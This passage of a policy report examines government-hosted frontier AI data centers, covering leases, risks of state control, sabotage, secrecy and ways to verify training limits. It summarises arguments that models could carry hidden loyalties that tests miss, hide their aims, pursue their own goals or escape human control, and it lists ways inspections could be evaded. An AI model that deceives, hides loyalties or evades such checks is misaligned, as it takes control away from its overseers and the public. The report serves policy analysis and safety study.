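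A government that owned the building and the chips would gain much more control, because officials could keep using the copy of the model stored there after the developer objected. The Pentagon could also cite the appeals court's reasoning to argue for such ownership, because a developer cannot easily alter a copy on a government network it cannot reach.

Moving abroad would not necessarily free a developer from US control. According to Harvard Law Review, access to model weights, unlike access to a chatbot, would probably count as a release of technology under the export rules. In May 2025, Commerce withdrew the rule that would have listed model weights as a controlled item, but it could send another letter.

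### When the government needs its tenant

A government that has built its plans around one tenant also risks losing jobs and revenue, and Pike County, Ohio, is the clearest case. According to the draft terms published by Pike County (2026), SB Energy expects the finished campus to provide about 2,500 permanent jobs with an average salary of $110,000, or $275 million a year in pay. The company would pay local governments and schools about $5.4 million a year for each operating building, in place of property tax. It would pay a further $300 million in three installments, when it finances the first, third and fifth buildings.

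If OpenAI stopped expanding after four of the 17 buildings, the county would not receive the last $100 million installment or about $70 million a year in payments for the other 13 buildings. It might therefore offer OpenAI more tax relief, or press Washington not to start a dispute that could drive the company away.

The federal government depends less on OpenAI than OpenAI does on it. If OpenAI left, the gas plants could probably sell their electricity to the grid, which is short of power, although the transmission lines might not carry all of it. Other developers were interested in the site in July. Still, few companies could take over 8 gigawatts quickly, and the administration has made the project a showpiece of its trade deal with Japan. Threatening to cut off OpenAI, the plants' main customer, would also put the government's own income from them at risk.

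SB Energy is in the weakest position because it depends heavily on OpenAI, its tenant. It has also agreed to buy at least $50 million of OpenAI's software and services through 2028, according to TechRepublic. SB Energy is therefore unlikely to press OpenAI hard to follow government terms that OpenAI dislikes.

The government can come to depend on a tenant's models too. If an agency builds its work around one developer's model, that developer can bargain over how the agency uses it, as Anthropic tried to do. The US government kept its bargaining advantage in that dispute partly because it had another supplier. OpenAI signed a contract for classified work a day after the administration moved against Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress. If a government host relied on one developer for rent, electricity sales and the models it used in classified work, a similar dispute would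 be much harder to win.

### Can a government use a lease to punish a developer?

A signed lease binds the government, so the tenant can sue for damages if an agency breaks it. Courts also expect the government to deal in good faith. In *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), the Supreme Court held the government liable for breaking promises to savings institutions after Congress changed the rules they operated under. But the court that hears most large contract claims against the United States usually awards money rather than ordering an agency to keep its promise. The *Winstar* decision also came seven years after the rules changed, and a developer losing $22 million a day might settle long before it could win such a case.

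The Constitution also limits retaliation. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects government contractors from losing their contracts because of what they say. The same principle would probably protect a tenant that criticized the president. The Court did not decide whether the First Amendment also protects companies bidding for their first contract. A government could therefore find it easier to reject a critic's bid than to evict a tenant for criticism, and a bidder turned down privately may never learn the reason.

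This protection is uncertain when officials cite national security, as Anthropic's cases show. The California court treated the designation as punishment for speech, while the appeals court accepted the security argument for a very similar designation. A tenant's case would be harder to win under lease terms like those proposed at Oak Ridge, which would let the department end a lease over a security risk without appeal.

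OpenAI would also have trouble suing the government over its Ohio site, because its leases there are with SB Energy and a company generally can't sue the government over a contract it didn't sign. If the Energy Department ended the ground lease under one of OpenAI's buildings, SB Energy would have to bring the claim for breach. OpenAI could seek any remedies its own lease provided against SB Energy, or sue the government directly if it could show that the decision was meant to punish it for its speech.

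## What are the dangers of gathering frontier computing in state-secured facilities?

A government that owned the building and the chips could keep using a model after its developer objected. That might help it restrain a reckless company, but it would also give a powerful technology to whoever runs the government. Critics worry that officials could use it to seize power, that a country could come to rely on one AI project, that a rival could attack the site, and that secrecy would hide mistakes and abuses. Private companies could cause versions of all four problems, so a fair assessment would compare government control with a few companies holding most of the computing.

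### Seizure of power

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from a research group, argues that advanced AI could let a small group or even one person take over a country, including an established democracy. The argument has five main premises:

1. Anyone who wants to seize power needs many people to cooperate. Soldiers, officials and workers can all refuse.
2. AI will outperform the best human experts at skills that help someone seize power, such as designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking. A leading project could run millions of copies at once.
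3. AI systems and robots could replace many of the people who might refuse. Leaders could have them built to obey one person, either openly or through a hidden loyalty that tests miss.
4. A few executives or officials could keep the best models to themselves, leaving nobody else with the tools to stop them.
5. A plotter doesn't need the whole army. Some past coups succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening.

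A guarded state facility matters most for the fourth premise, because officials there control who can reach the model. Good security can make a plot easier, since the very small group that RAND wanted working directly with the weights would be harder for spies to infiltrate but also easier for a plotter to win over. Human guards could, however, refuse an illegal order.

Some of Forethought's scenarios for seizing power don't require robot soldiers. In one, a head of state cites national security to put all frontier AI under a new agency, and keeps the AI's best political and legal advice for himself. He wins landslide elections, spies on the public and prosecutes opponents selectively. Eventually he is strong enough to dissolve the legislature.

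The historical part of the argument is well supported. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and notes that coup attempts are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to the country's institutions and expect other soldiers to be too. The part about AI is a forecast. Researchers have trained models to hide their aims, but in 2025 Forethought considered this deception basic and easy to discover. It also said the danger depended on AI much more capable than any that existed then. Models have improved a lot since, which makes the forecast easier to believe, although armies still consist mostly of people.

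A company's chief executive could arguably do the same thing with fewer people watching. Forethought partly agrees, and considers the leaders of AI projects the most likely people to plant secret loyalties. But an executive doesn't command an army, and companies with similar models can expose or resist one another. State custody therefore looks more dangerous than several competing companies, though perhaps no more dangerous than one company far ahead of the rest.

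A commenter in the online discussion *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that someone who uses AI to seize power could lose that power to a model with its own aims, because they have to trust the AI and can't easily use people to check it.

Forethought proposes training models to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone plant a hidden loyalty. Independent auditors would get access to the model's internals, training data and code to search for such loyalties. Developers would also store a digital fingerprint of the finished weights in several places, which would reveal later tampering but not a loyalty added during training. Militaries would buy AI from several suppliers, and no single person would control enough of it to stage a coup.

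A leader could remove many of these safeguards. Forethought is more hopeful about contracts, because a government can't change a supplier's terms of service by itself. Forethought also wants both the government and the supplier to be able to veto especially dangerous uses. American policy has since moved away from this approach, as Trump's June 2026 memorandum and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic show.

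### A single national project

Some proposals for a national effort would put most frontier computing under one authority. State security doesn't require this, since a government could guard several competing developers. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) discusses how merging Western projects into one would affect racing, security and the concentration of power.

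Companies that fear being overtaken have a reason to neglect safety, and a merger would remove their Western competitors. The safety benefit might be modest, because regulation could also slow a race between companies. Competition can also improve safety when rivals examine each other's models or publish safety research to look responsible.

The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling computing could lengthen the American lead, and a country with a long lead can more easily pause before a dangerous step. But China might merge its own projects, try harder to steal the American model, or blockade Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. Bureaucracy could also slow the American project. And a president who had justified the project as a race against China would find it hard to announce a pause.

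A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could draw on the government's best protection against theft. But it would attract more determined thieves, and a very large project might have more staff and buildings to protect than several small ones. The government could instead protect several companies, or require them to protect themselves.

The clearest danger is that power would become more concentrated. If the project had no rivals, fewer outsiders would have both the expertise and the incentive to expose wrongdoing. The project would also have less reason to sell its best models, and would probably work more closely with the president. A government could reduce these problems by letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models, or by barring the project from political lobbying. But it could later reverse these policies, whereas competing companies have to keep offering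 good models or lose their customers.

Forethought concludes that the overall effect of merging AI projects into one is very unclear, but guesses that it would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. This guess depends partly on how likely AI is to escape human control, and Forethought puts the risk of catastrophe from that at less than 10%. Someone who thinks the risk is much higher has more reason to accept a single project, provided it would reduce racing. Forethought also accepts that its guess would be wrong if only a single project could be made secure enough.

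Rising training costs could also shrink the private market to one developer. Forethought expects fewer projects, but not necessarily just one. Suppose, hypothetically, that a frontier model costs $100 billion to develop and the market for such models brings in $250 billion. Two companies could split the revenue evenly and each make a $25 billion profit. Antitrust law also discourages private monopolies, whereas a national project would be a monopoly the government chose to create.

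In an intermediate arrangement, a central project could do only the first, most expensive stage of training and the safety tests, then share models almost as good as its best with several companies. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) examines another arrangement, a project run jointly by several governments that might be able to check one another, but describes most of its contents as work in progress.

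### Attack by a rival state

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rivals would try to stop a country from building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The country might gain weapons that defeat its rivals' nuclear deterrents, or it might lose control of the AI and endanger everyone. Either prospect gives rivals a reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

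Sabotage could start with cyberattacks or secret corruption of a model and, in extreme cases, escalate to destroying data centers or chip supply chains, according to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). Hendrycks and colleagues note that satellites could easily spot a national project in a desert compound. Burying the facilities would be difficult because AI data centers are huge and give off a lot of heat. They still favor remote sites for data centers because an attack there would kill fewer civilians.

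Critics doubt different parts of this argument:

- AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that countries can't reliably observe each other's progress. A satellite can see a cooling plant but not what the chips are training.
- Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, doubt that the threat would deter anyone. A country that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys, so it might as well continue.
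- Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, is skeptical that sabotage threats would work as nuclear deterrence has. With Oscar Delaney, Wildeford also questions whether one country could gain a decisive lead when the United States and China are probably only months apart.
- Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence. They add that fear of a first strike, even if unjustified, could still make states quick to attack in a crisis.

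Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that poor visibility and miscalculation are dangers of any race to superintelligence, whether or not states adopt MAIM. In their view, the threat would be useful even if it didn't stop a rival, because the rival would have to spend heavily on defenses and might choose less risky methods. They also expect that AI would need months or years to reach superintelligence after completely taking over AI research. A small lead could become decisive in that period, but rivals would have time to react.

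Nuclear weapons are probably the best reason to doubt that China would bomb an American data center in peacetime. They are less likely to deter cyberattacks, which would also be easier to deny. However, *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) warns that an adversary might accept even the risk of nuclear war if it expected the United States to use powerful AI to destroy its independence.

Strong security could make an attack more likely. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that countries with weak AI programs, such as Russia, might prefer war if they lost hope of disrupting a rival's project or stealing its best models. An SL5 facility would be built to take away that hope. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise countries not to harden their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. But leaving frontier models easy to steal would sacrifice a great deal of security to reassure Russia.

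RAND researchers have suggested other ways to reduce the danger. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* adds mutual restraint and assurances between rivals. Resilience seems the easiest to start with, because a country can spread out its data centers without anyone else's agreement.

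### What happened to data centers in the Gulf

Iran's drone strikes on Amazon's data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain offer some evidence that data centers can become targets in war. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* describes the strikes as possibly the first time anyone had targeted data centers in a war.

Amazon said the strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and that water used against fires did further harm (Chan, 2026, *Iran's revenge*). Data centers in both countries were still offline in September, according to *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (Hindustan Times, 2026). Markovic (2026) reported in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* that some customers lost data permanently. In July, Iran's Revolutionary Guards and state-linked media said Iran had destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain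 with cruise missiles, but *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (TechSpot, 2026) cites no other source for this.

Amazon groups its data centers into zones up to 100 kilometers apart, so that the others can take over when one fails. CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* notes that this design has limits when an attacker hits several sites in the same region. A developer should therefore keep backup copies of its model weights much farther away.

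The attacks show that private ownership doesn't protect a data center in wartime. They are much weaker evidence about whether a rival would bomb a training campus in Ohio, because the Gulf sites were within easy reach of Iranian drones, in countries without nuclear weapons, and there is no sign that Iran was trying to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

Military use could make a site a more likely target. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) considers it plausible that states will target data centers that train or run military AI. It adds that they could attack supply chains, or use propaganda to stir up local anger at data centers and the power and water projects they need. A government facility would probably have better air defenses than Amazon's data centers, and striking it would be an attack on the state itself, which should deter rivals in peacetime. But in wartime it would be a more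 obvious target than a commercial campus.

The larger a site is, the more computing a single attack could disable, whoever owns it. A successful attack on the finished Portsmouth campus could disable 8 gigawatts. If a developer spread the same computing over eight distant campuses, an attacker would have to succeed eight times to disable all of it.

### Loss of outside scrutiny

Classification makes it a crime to share certain information with people who lack official permission. It can protect a model from spies, but it also keeps out people who might find mistakes or abuse. An independent evaluator could not test a classified model without a clearance and the government's consent.

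Secrecy may also keep evidence from the courts. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the widows of three civilians killed in a military plane crash sued the government, which refused to hand over the accident report. The Supreme Court accepted the refusal on security grounds without reading the report. When the families obtained it decades later, it described maintenance failures and apparently gave no details of the secret equipment on board. If a secret AI system harmed someone, the government could similarly withhold evidence the victim needed in court.

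Staff can report classified wrongdoing to an inspector general or to the intelligence committees in Congress, but they risk prosecution if they go to a journalist. They can also lose their clearances and therefore their jobs. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employment appeals could not review the reasons for denying a clearance. Congress has since banned agencies from using clearances to punish whistleblowers, but employees may struggle to prove that motive.

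Journalists would have much less information about a secret government campus. Much of what the public knows about the Ohio campus comes from permit applications and from SB Energy's filing for its stock offering. A secret government campus would have no private investors to inform, so it would not need to make a filing like SB Energy's.

Companies also keep secrets, and Forethought noted in 2025 that no rule required developers to publicly disclose what their internal models could do. A congressional committee can also demand that a government laboratory answer questions a company might refuse to answer. But a company can let outsiders in without the government's permission, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt published an investigation of OpenAI's agents. Former employees who speak out may break a confidentiality agreement, but they don't usually risk prison. State custody could therefore let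 a few cleared legislators learn more about frontier AI while everyone else learns less.

A government could avoid much of this danger by classifying less. A model's weights and some of its training methods have to stay secret, but the rules it follows and most of its safety test results usually don't. Forethought proposes giving full information to many of the project's employees, to expert bodies, and to legislators from all major parties, and publishing redacted versions for everyone else.

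### What a ground lease changes

An ordinary ground lease creates little risk of a coup or of excessive secrecy. The tenant owns the chips and decides who uses the model, so officials have no copy to misuse and no special reason to classify the work. A lease also doesn't concentrate frontier development in a single project, because OpenAI's competitors can still build elsewhere. But a government that gave all its best sites to one company would help it pull ahead.

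Unlike the other dangers, the risk of attack depends partly on where the data center stands. The Army wants tenants' power plants to supply its bases during an outage. An enemy trying to cut a base's power would then have a reason to bomb the plant, and might hit the data center next door even if the data center served only civilians.

Classified work stays secret even when the facility is privately owned. The Army's preferred Top Secret campus would have a private owner but would shut out journalists and uncleared evaluators, just as a government laboratory would.

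### Which safeguards help with which danger?

| Safeguard | Seizure of power | Single project | Attack | Loss of scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several distant sites, one operator | Little help | No help | Strong help | No help |
| Several independent operators | Strong help | Removes the problem | Helps if their sites are far apart | Some help, since rivals can expose problems |
| Oversight by legislators and courts | Strong help if they have technical advice | Some help | Little help | Strong help |
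| Logs that outsiders can check | Helps to detect misuse | Some help | No help | Strong help |
| Split authority | Strong help if the decision makers are independent | Some help | No help | Little help |

Splitting authority is easy, but the people who share it must be independent. Suppose one official in ten would approve an illegal order to remove a model's safeguards. If the order needs three approvals and the officials decide independently, the chance that it goes through falls from 10% to 0.1%. If the president can replace any of them at will, the chance could stay close to 10%. It would be safer for different institutions to choose the officials, such as the agency, the legislature and the developer.

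Logs have a similar weakness, because officials who misuse a model could also delete the record. A second institution should hold a copy that the operator can't alter. The logs may reveal secrets, so some reviewers would need security clearances.

Using several sites conflicts with some of the security advice. The SL5 draft favors one large training site, and every extra copy of the weights gives thieves another target. As a compromise, a developer could train at one site and keep an encrypted backup of the weights far away. The backup would preserve the model after an attack, but the developer would still need spare chips elsewhere to continue its work.

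Having several independent operators would help with more of these dangers than any other safeguard in the table. But it would also bring back the race between companies that a single project was meant to end, so the government would need another way to slow the race, such as requiring approval before anyone trains a much more capable model.

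## Could state-hosted computing help governments oversee training and verify treaties?

A government that hosts a developer's computing is well placed to check what the developer does with it. Hosting helps much less with a treaty, because other countries would have to check the host, which controls the site and might be running a secret project elsewhere.

### Checking a tenant and checking a state

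Hosting a data center mainly makes a government's checks faster and harder to obstruct. The government can count chips as they arrive, read the electricity meter and send in officials at short notice. To go further, it needs lease terms that the Oak Ridge offer lacks, such as a right to examine training records or an evaluation agreement like the one in Biden's revoked order. A lease also covers only one site, so a developer could do any training it wanted to hide at a private campus. A law covering every large data center would close that gap without requiring government land.

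Under a treaty, the government is the party being inspected rather than the inspector. Its guards control access to the site, and its officials may supply the electricity readings. Inspectors have to establish that a country's declaration is correct, meaning that the declared sites do what the country says they do, and complete, meaning that there are no other sites. Hosting can help them check correctness but does almost nothing to help them check completeness. After the 1991 Gulf War, nuclear inspectors learned that Iraq had been running a secret weapons program, partly in buildings at a research center they had been visiting regularly.

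Hosting data centers on government land does give governments a legal advantage in arranging inspections. In the United States, international inspectors generally need the owner's consent or a warrant to enter a private chemical plant, and the owner of a private data center could probably insist on the same. A government landlord can write the inspectors' access into the lease before construction starts. But access would be hardest to arrange at the most secure sites. Chinese inspectors would probably be easier to admit to the open parcel at Oak Ridge than to a Top Secret building on an Army base.

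### Where the methods come from

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed an early system for checking compliance with rules on large training runs. AI chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory, which an inspector could later retrieve. Developers would keep enough records of each run to prove how they had produced those weights. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could secretly stockpile chips. The system would not affect consumer devices and would keep the developer's models and data confidential.

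Later work assumes that any one of these checks might fail. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six layers of verification, of which some are built into the chips, some use separate equipment, and some rely on people, such as whistleblower programs. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) makes pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics to make its conclusions more robust. A Lawfare commentary that builds on a report about international verification concludes that checking AI agreements is possible but not trivial.

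The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to stop the race to superintelligence, drafted a treaty in November 2025. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 calculations, about a hundredth of what it took to train a recent frontier model, and bring large groups of AI chips into monitored facilities. Private companies could still own the chips, but every large site would come under state supervision that today's leases don't require.

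### What each method can detect

**Counting chips.** Inspectors compare the manufacturer's sales records with the chips in the racks, then seal the racks so they can tell if anyone has opened them. They can check a random sample instead of every chip. If 1% of the chips at a site differed from the declaration, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of finding at least one of them, even at a site with hundreds of thousands of chips. The result is unreliable if the host can steer inspectors toward particular racks, and it doesn't cover chips at undeclared sites.

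**Measuring power.** Metering a site's main power supply gives an upper bound on how much computing the site could have done. It can also confirm that a site meant to be idle is idle. It cannot reliably distinguish training from inference, and the readings would be worthless if the site had another, unmetered supply. Satellite images of the cooling equipment offer a rough cross-check.

**Sealing or monitoring network links.** A chip that answers users mostly exchanges data with a few neighbors, unlike the chips in a large training run. Inspectors could divide a site into small groups of chips with only slow links between them, or attach devices that record the traffic. Either measure would support a claim that the site is serving customers and not training a frontier model. A hidden cable would defeat these measures, and new training methods that need less communication would weaken them.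 The developer would also worry about the monitoring devices, since a spy could use one to steal the model that an air gap is meant to protect.

**Recording training runs.** During training, the developer logs its code, data and model snapshots, and immediately gives inspectors a digital fingerprint of each record. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the record's contents, but inspectors can use it to detect any later changes. This method doesn't catch a developer that disables the recording on some chips or logs false information from the start.

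**Re-running samples.** Inspectors pick a few segments of the recorded run, repeat them on machines they trust, and check whether they get nearly the same weights. Chips round numbers slightly differently, so the weights rarely match exactly, and inspectors must allow a tolerance that a cheating developer could exploit. The method takes little computing, though. If a developer divides a run of 10^26 calculations into 100,000 segments and inspectors repeat 300 of them, they need 3 × 10^23 calculations, or about 24 days on a single modern rack. If the developer had faked 1% of the segments, the inspectors would again have a 95% chance of finding at least one. This would test whether the records they received were genuine, but it wouldn't reveal whether the developer had withheld others.

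Under **managed access**, inspectors who find a discrepancy ask to see a particular room or rack. The host can cover unrelated equipment and choose the route, but it has to let them settle the agreed question. For a training run, inspectors might retrieve a snapshot, test it in a sealed room on the site, and take out only a yes-or-no answer. This can resolve suspicions raised by remote readings. A host could defeat the inspection by delaying it for a few days, because deleting or replacing software is much faster than moving a uranium plant.

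### Example: what a gigawatt could train in 30 days

Suppose a site draws 1 gigawatt from the grid and uses all its chips for training for 30 days. The estimate needs five assumptions:

- Cooling and other overhead take 20% of the electricity, which leaves 800 megawatts for computing.
- Each rack of 72 GPUs draws 140 kilowatts, including its share of the network equipment. The site then has about 5,700 racks and 411,000 GPUs.
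- Each GPU can perform 5 × 10^15 calculations a second in 8-bit arithmetic, about the top speed of the chips in Lux at Oak Ridge.
- The GPUs average 40% of that speed.
- Nothing breaks down for long, so they run for all 2.59 million seconds.

Multiplying these gives 411,000 × 5 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2.59 million, or about 2.1 × 10^27 calculations. That is enough to train a recent frontier model about twenty times, but the estimate depends heavily on the assumptions.

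| Changed assumption | Calculations in 30 days |
|---|---|
| None | 2.1 × 10^27 |
| 16-bit arithmetic, at half the speed | 1.1 × 10^27 |
| GPUs average 25% of top speed | 1.3 × 10^27 |
| Newer chips do twice as much per watt | 4.3 × 10^27 |
| Half the chips serve customers | 1.1 × 10^27 |
| 16-bit arithmetic, 25% of top speed and half the chips serving customers | 3.3 × 10^26 |

An inspector who knew only the site's power could therefore tell little about what it had trained. A run of 10^26 calculations would take 34 hours on the whole site, or a month on less than 5% of it. If the GPUs averaged 42% of their top speed rather than 40%, the extra calculations would be enough for a hidden run of that size. The site could exceed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's treaty limit of 10^24 calculations in 20 minutes.

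Power readings could still show that a site was almost completely shut down, or that a developer's records covered far less computing than its electricity use implied. To verify anything more detailed, inspectors would need records of the jobs run on nearly every chip.

### What nuclear inspections can teach

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't require the five countries it recognizes as nuclear-armed to accept inspections, but all five have offered some of their civilian sites for inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked body. The United States excludes anything with direct significance for national security, and the agency chooses a few sites from the rest. IAEA inspectors have already visited two of the sites the Energy Department has promised for AI. They have checked surplus plutonium at Savannah River, and in the late 1990s they verified the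 dilution of highly enriched uranium at Portsmouth.

President Johnson offered these inspections in 1967 partly to reassure countries such as West Germany and Japan, which feared that inspections would burden only their own nuclear industries. The inspections were never meant to prove that the United States had no hidden weapons, since everyone knew it had thousands. A government could similarly open one state-hosted AI campus to inspectors from a rival country. This would show that the host accepts the same burden it asks of others and let both sides learn which methods work, but it would prove nothing about the host's other data centers.

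Uranium enrichment plants offer a better model for protecting secrets. The design of the centrifuges is sensitive, but inspectors need to know that a plant isn't making weapons-grade material. Since the 1980s they have been able to enter the centrifuge halls at some plants with about two hours' notice, following agreed routes. The host may also suspect that the inspectors' equipment is bugged, while the inspectors may suspect that the host will tamper with it. One solution is for inspectors to bring several identical devices, install one chosen at random and let the host take another apart.

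Politics can still prevent an agreement that the technology would allow. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Both numbers reflected how much uncertainty each government would accept, not a seismologist's calculation. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the ones that required inspections.

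Daley applies this to a possible agreement between the United States and China, under which each would declare any training run above a certain size in advance. National laws would require data centers to keep tamper-evident records. A jointly run office would compare those records with lists of chips and ask for managed access if they didn't match. But the information that reassures one side may also show it where the other is vulnerable. AI makes this worse because better analysis of the same records reveals more secrets as well as more cheating. The agreement also depends on neither side expecting a small lead to become permanent, since a country that thinks it is about to win has little reason to warn its rival.

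A neutral third party could ease some of the suspicion. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* proposes that Australia provide verification, but Australia is a close American ally and might find it hard to convince Beijing of its neutrality.

Nuclear inspections are probably a better guide to how to inspect AI data centers than to how often. A country usually needs months or years to build an enrichment plant, so inspectors who visit regularly have a fair chance of catching it. Chips can switch from permitted to forbidden work in minutes, so inspectors would have to monitor them continuously.

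### Evaluators inside the companies

An organization can oversee training without hosting the computing. Staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026, where they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data, including data on training compute, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at around twice its earlier rate.

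The access also allowed METR to question Anthropic's judgment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's models as of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A government hosting the data center could not have learned this by metering electricity or counting chips.

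Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can remove certain kinds of confidential information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of what the company can't publish, and a treaty inspector would want to check that information. METR's conclusions may be sound, but a rival government would have to trust them without seeing much of the evidence behind them.

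OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. In November it signed agreements with METR and three other organizations, some of which have published the terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their own controls. The team may publicly explain the limits OpenAI put on its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own alignment tests. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program* (2026) found the program much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the program falls short of the promise but welcomes the choice of evaluators.

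Unlike a host government, embedded evaluators can follow a developer's work wherever its chips are. They can also talk to staff, who may know about a project that the records leave out. But they are there only by invitation. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord in September that calls for outside auditors but sets no consequences for ignoring it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). A lease could require the developer to give evaluators access, at least for work on the host's land, and the host could compare their findings with its own readings of power and chips.

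### Would rivals believe a promise to slow down?

Developers now have a more immediate reason to want credible checks. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called embedded evaluators the key to making any commitment to pace development verifiable. He wanted companies in democratic countries to coordinate next, and democracies to then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments.

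Both companies made more specific proposals in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. The law would also set a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a company could use a much more capable new model to improve future models. Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

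OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people, which would loosen as safeguards improved (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested basing the limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Replying for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) said this measure doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, a later stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. A developer could therefore stay within a limit on pretraining loss and still make its models much more capable.

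The proposals differ a lot in how easily a rival could check them.

| Proposal | What a rival would need to know | Would readings at the site help? |
|---|---|---|
| Limits based on pretraining loss (OpenAI) | How well each new model predicts an agreed set of texts | No; someone has to test the model |
| Waiting period before using a new model for research (Anthropic) | Who is using the model inside the company, and for what | Hardly; this takes internal logs and interviews |
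| Delay of a training run (Anthropic) | Which jobs the chips ran | Only with job records, because the chips can do other work |
| Cap on compute for AI research (AI Futures Project) | How the developer divides its chips between research and customers | Yes, together with job records |

The cap on research compute fits hosting best, because compute is physical and a host can partly measure it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, prefers this cap to blocking models that reach certain capabilities without better safeguards. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic published figures on how it allocates its compute and said that embedded evaluators would monitor them, which would make such a cap easier to check.

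Amodei and Lifland disagree about how much depends on China. Amodei thinks developers can make the risks very small with the right choices, and he opposes a pause. He puts American models' lead over Chinese ones at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. Lifland argues that making AI safe will take many years of slower progress, far more than that lead allows. He wants a pause in AI research, followed by a serious attempt at an international deal. If Lifland is right, embedded evaluators at American companies won't be enough, because each country will need evidence it can check for itself.

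The tools for producing that evidence are still in development. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* argues that they would let the two countries slow down without naively trusting each other, although Amodo has an interest in promoting the technology. In *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, judges that the technical tools aren't ready to use. A treaty to pause training today would therefore probably mean shutting down data centers and relying on inspectors and satellites. A shutdown would be fairly easy to verify at known sites, but it would cut off customers who use those data centers for ordinary work. With better tools, the data centers could resume inference while training stayed banned.
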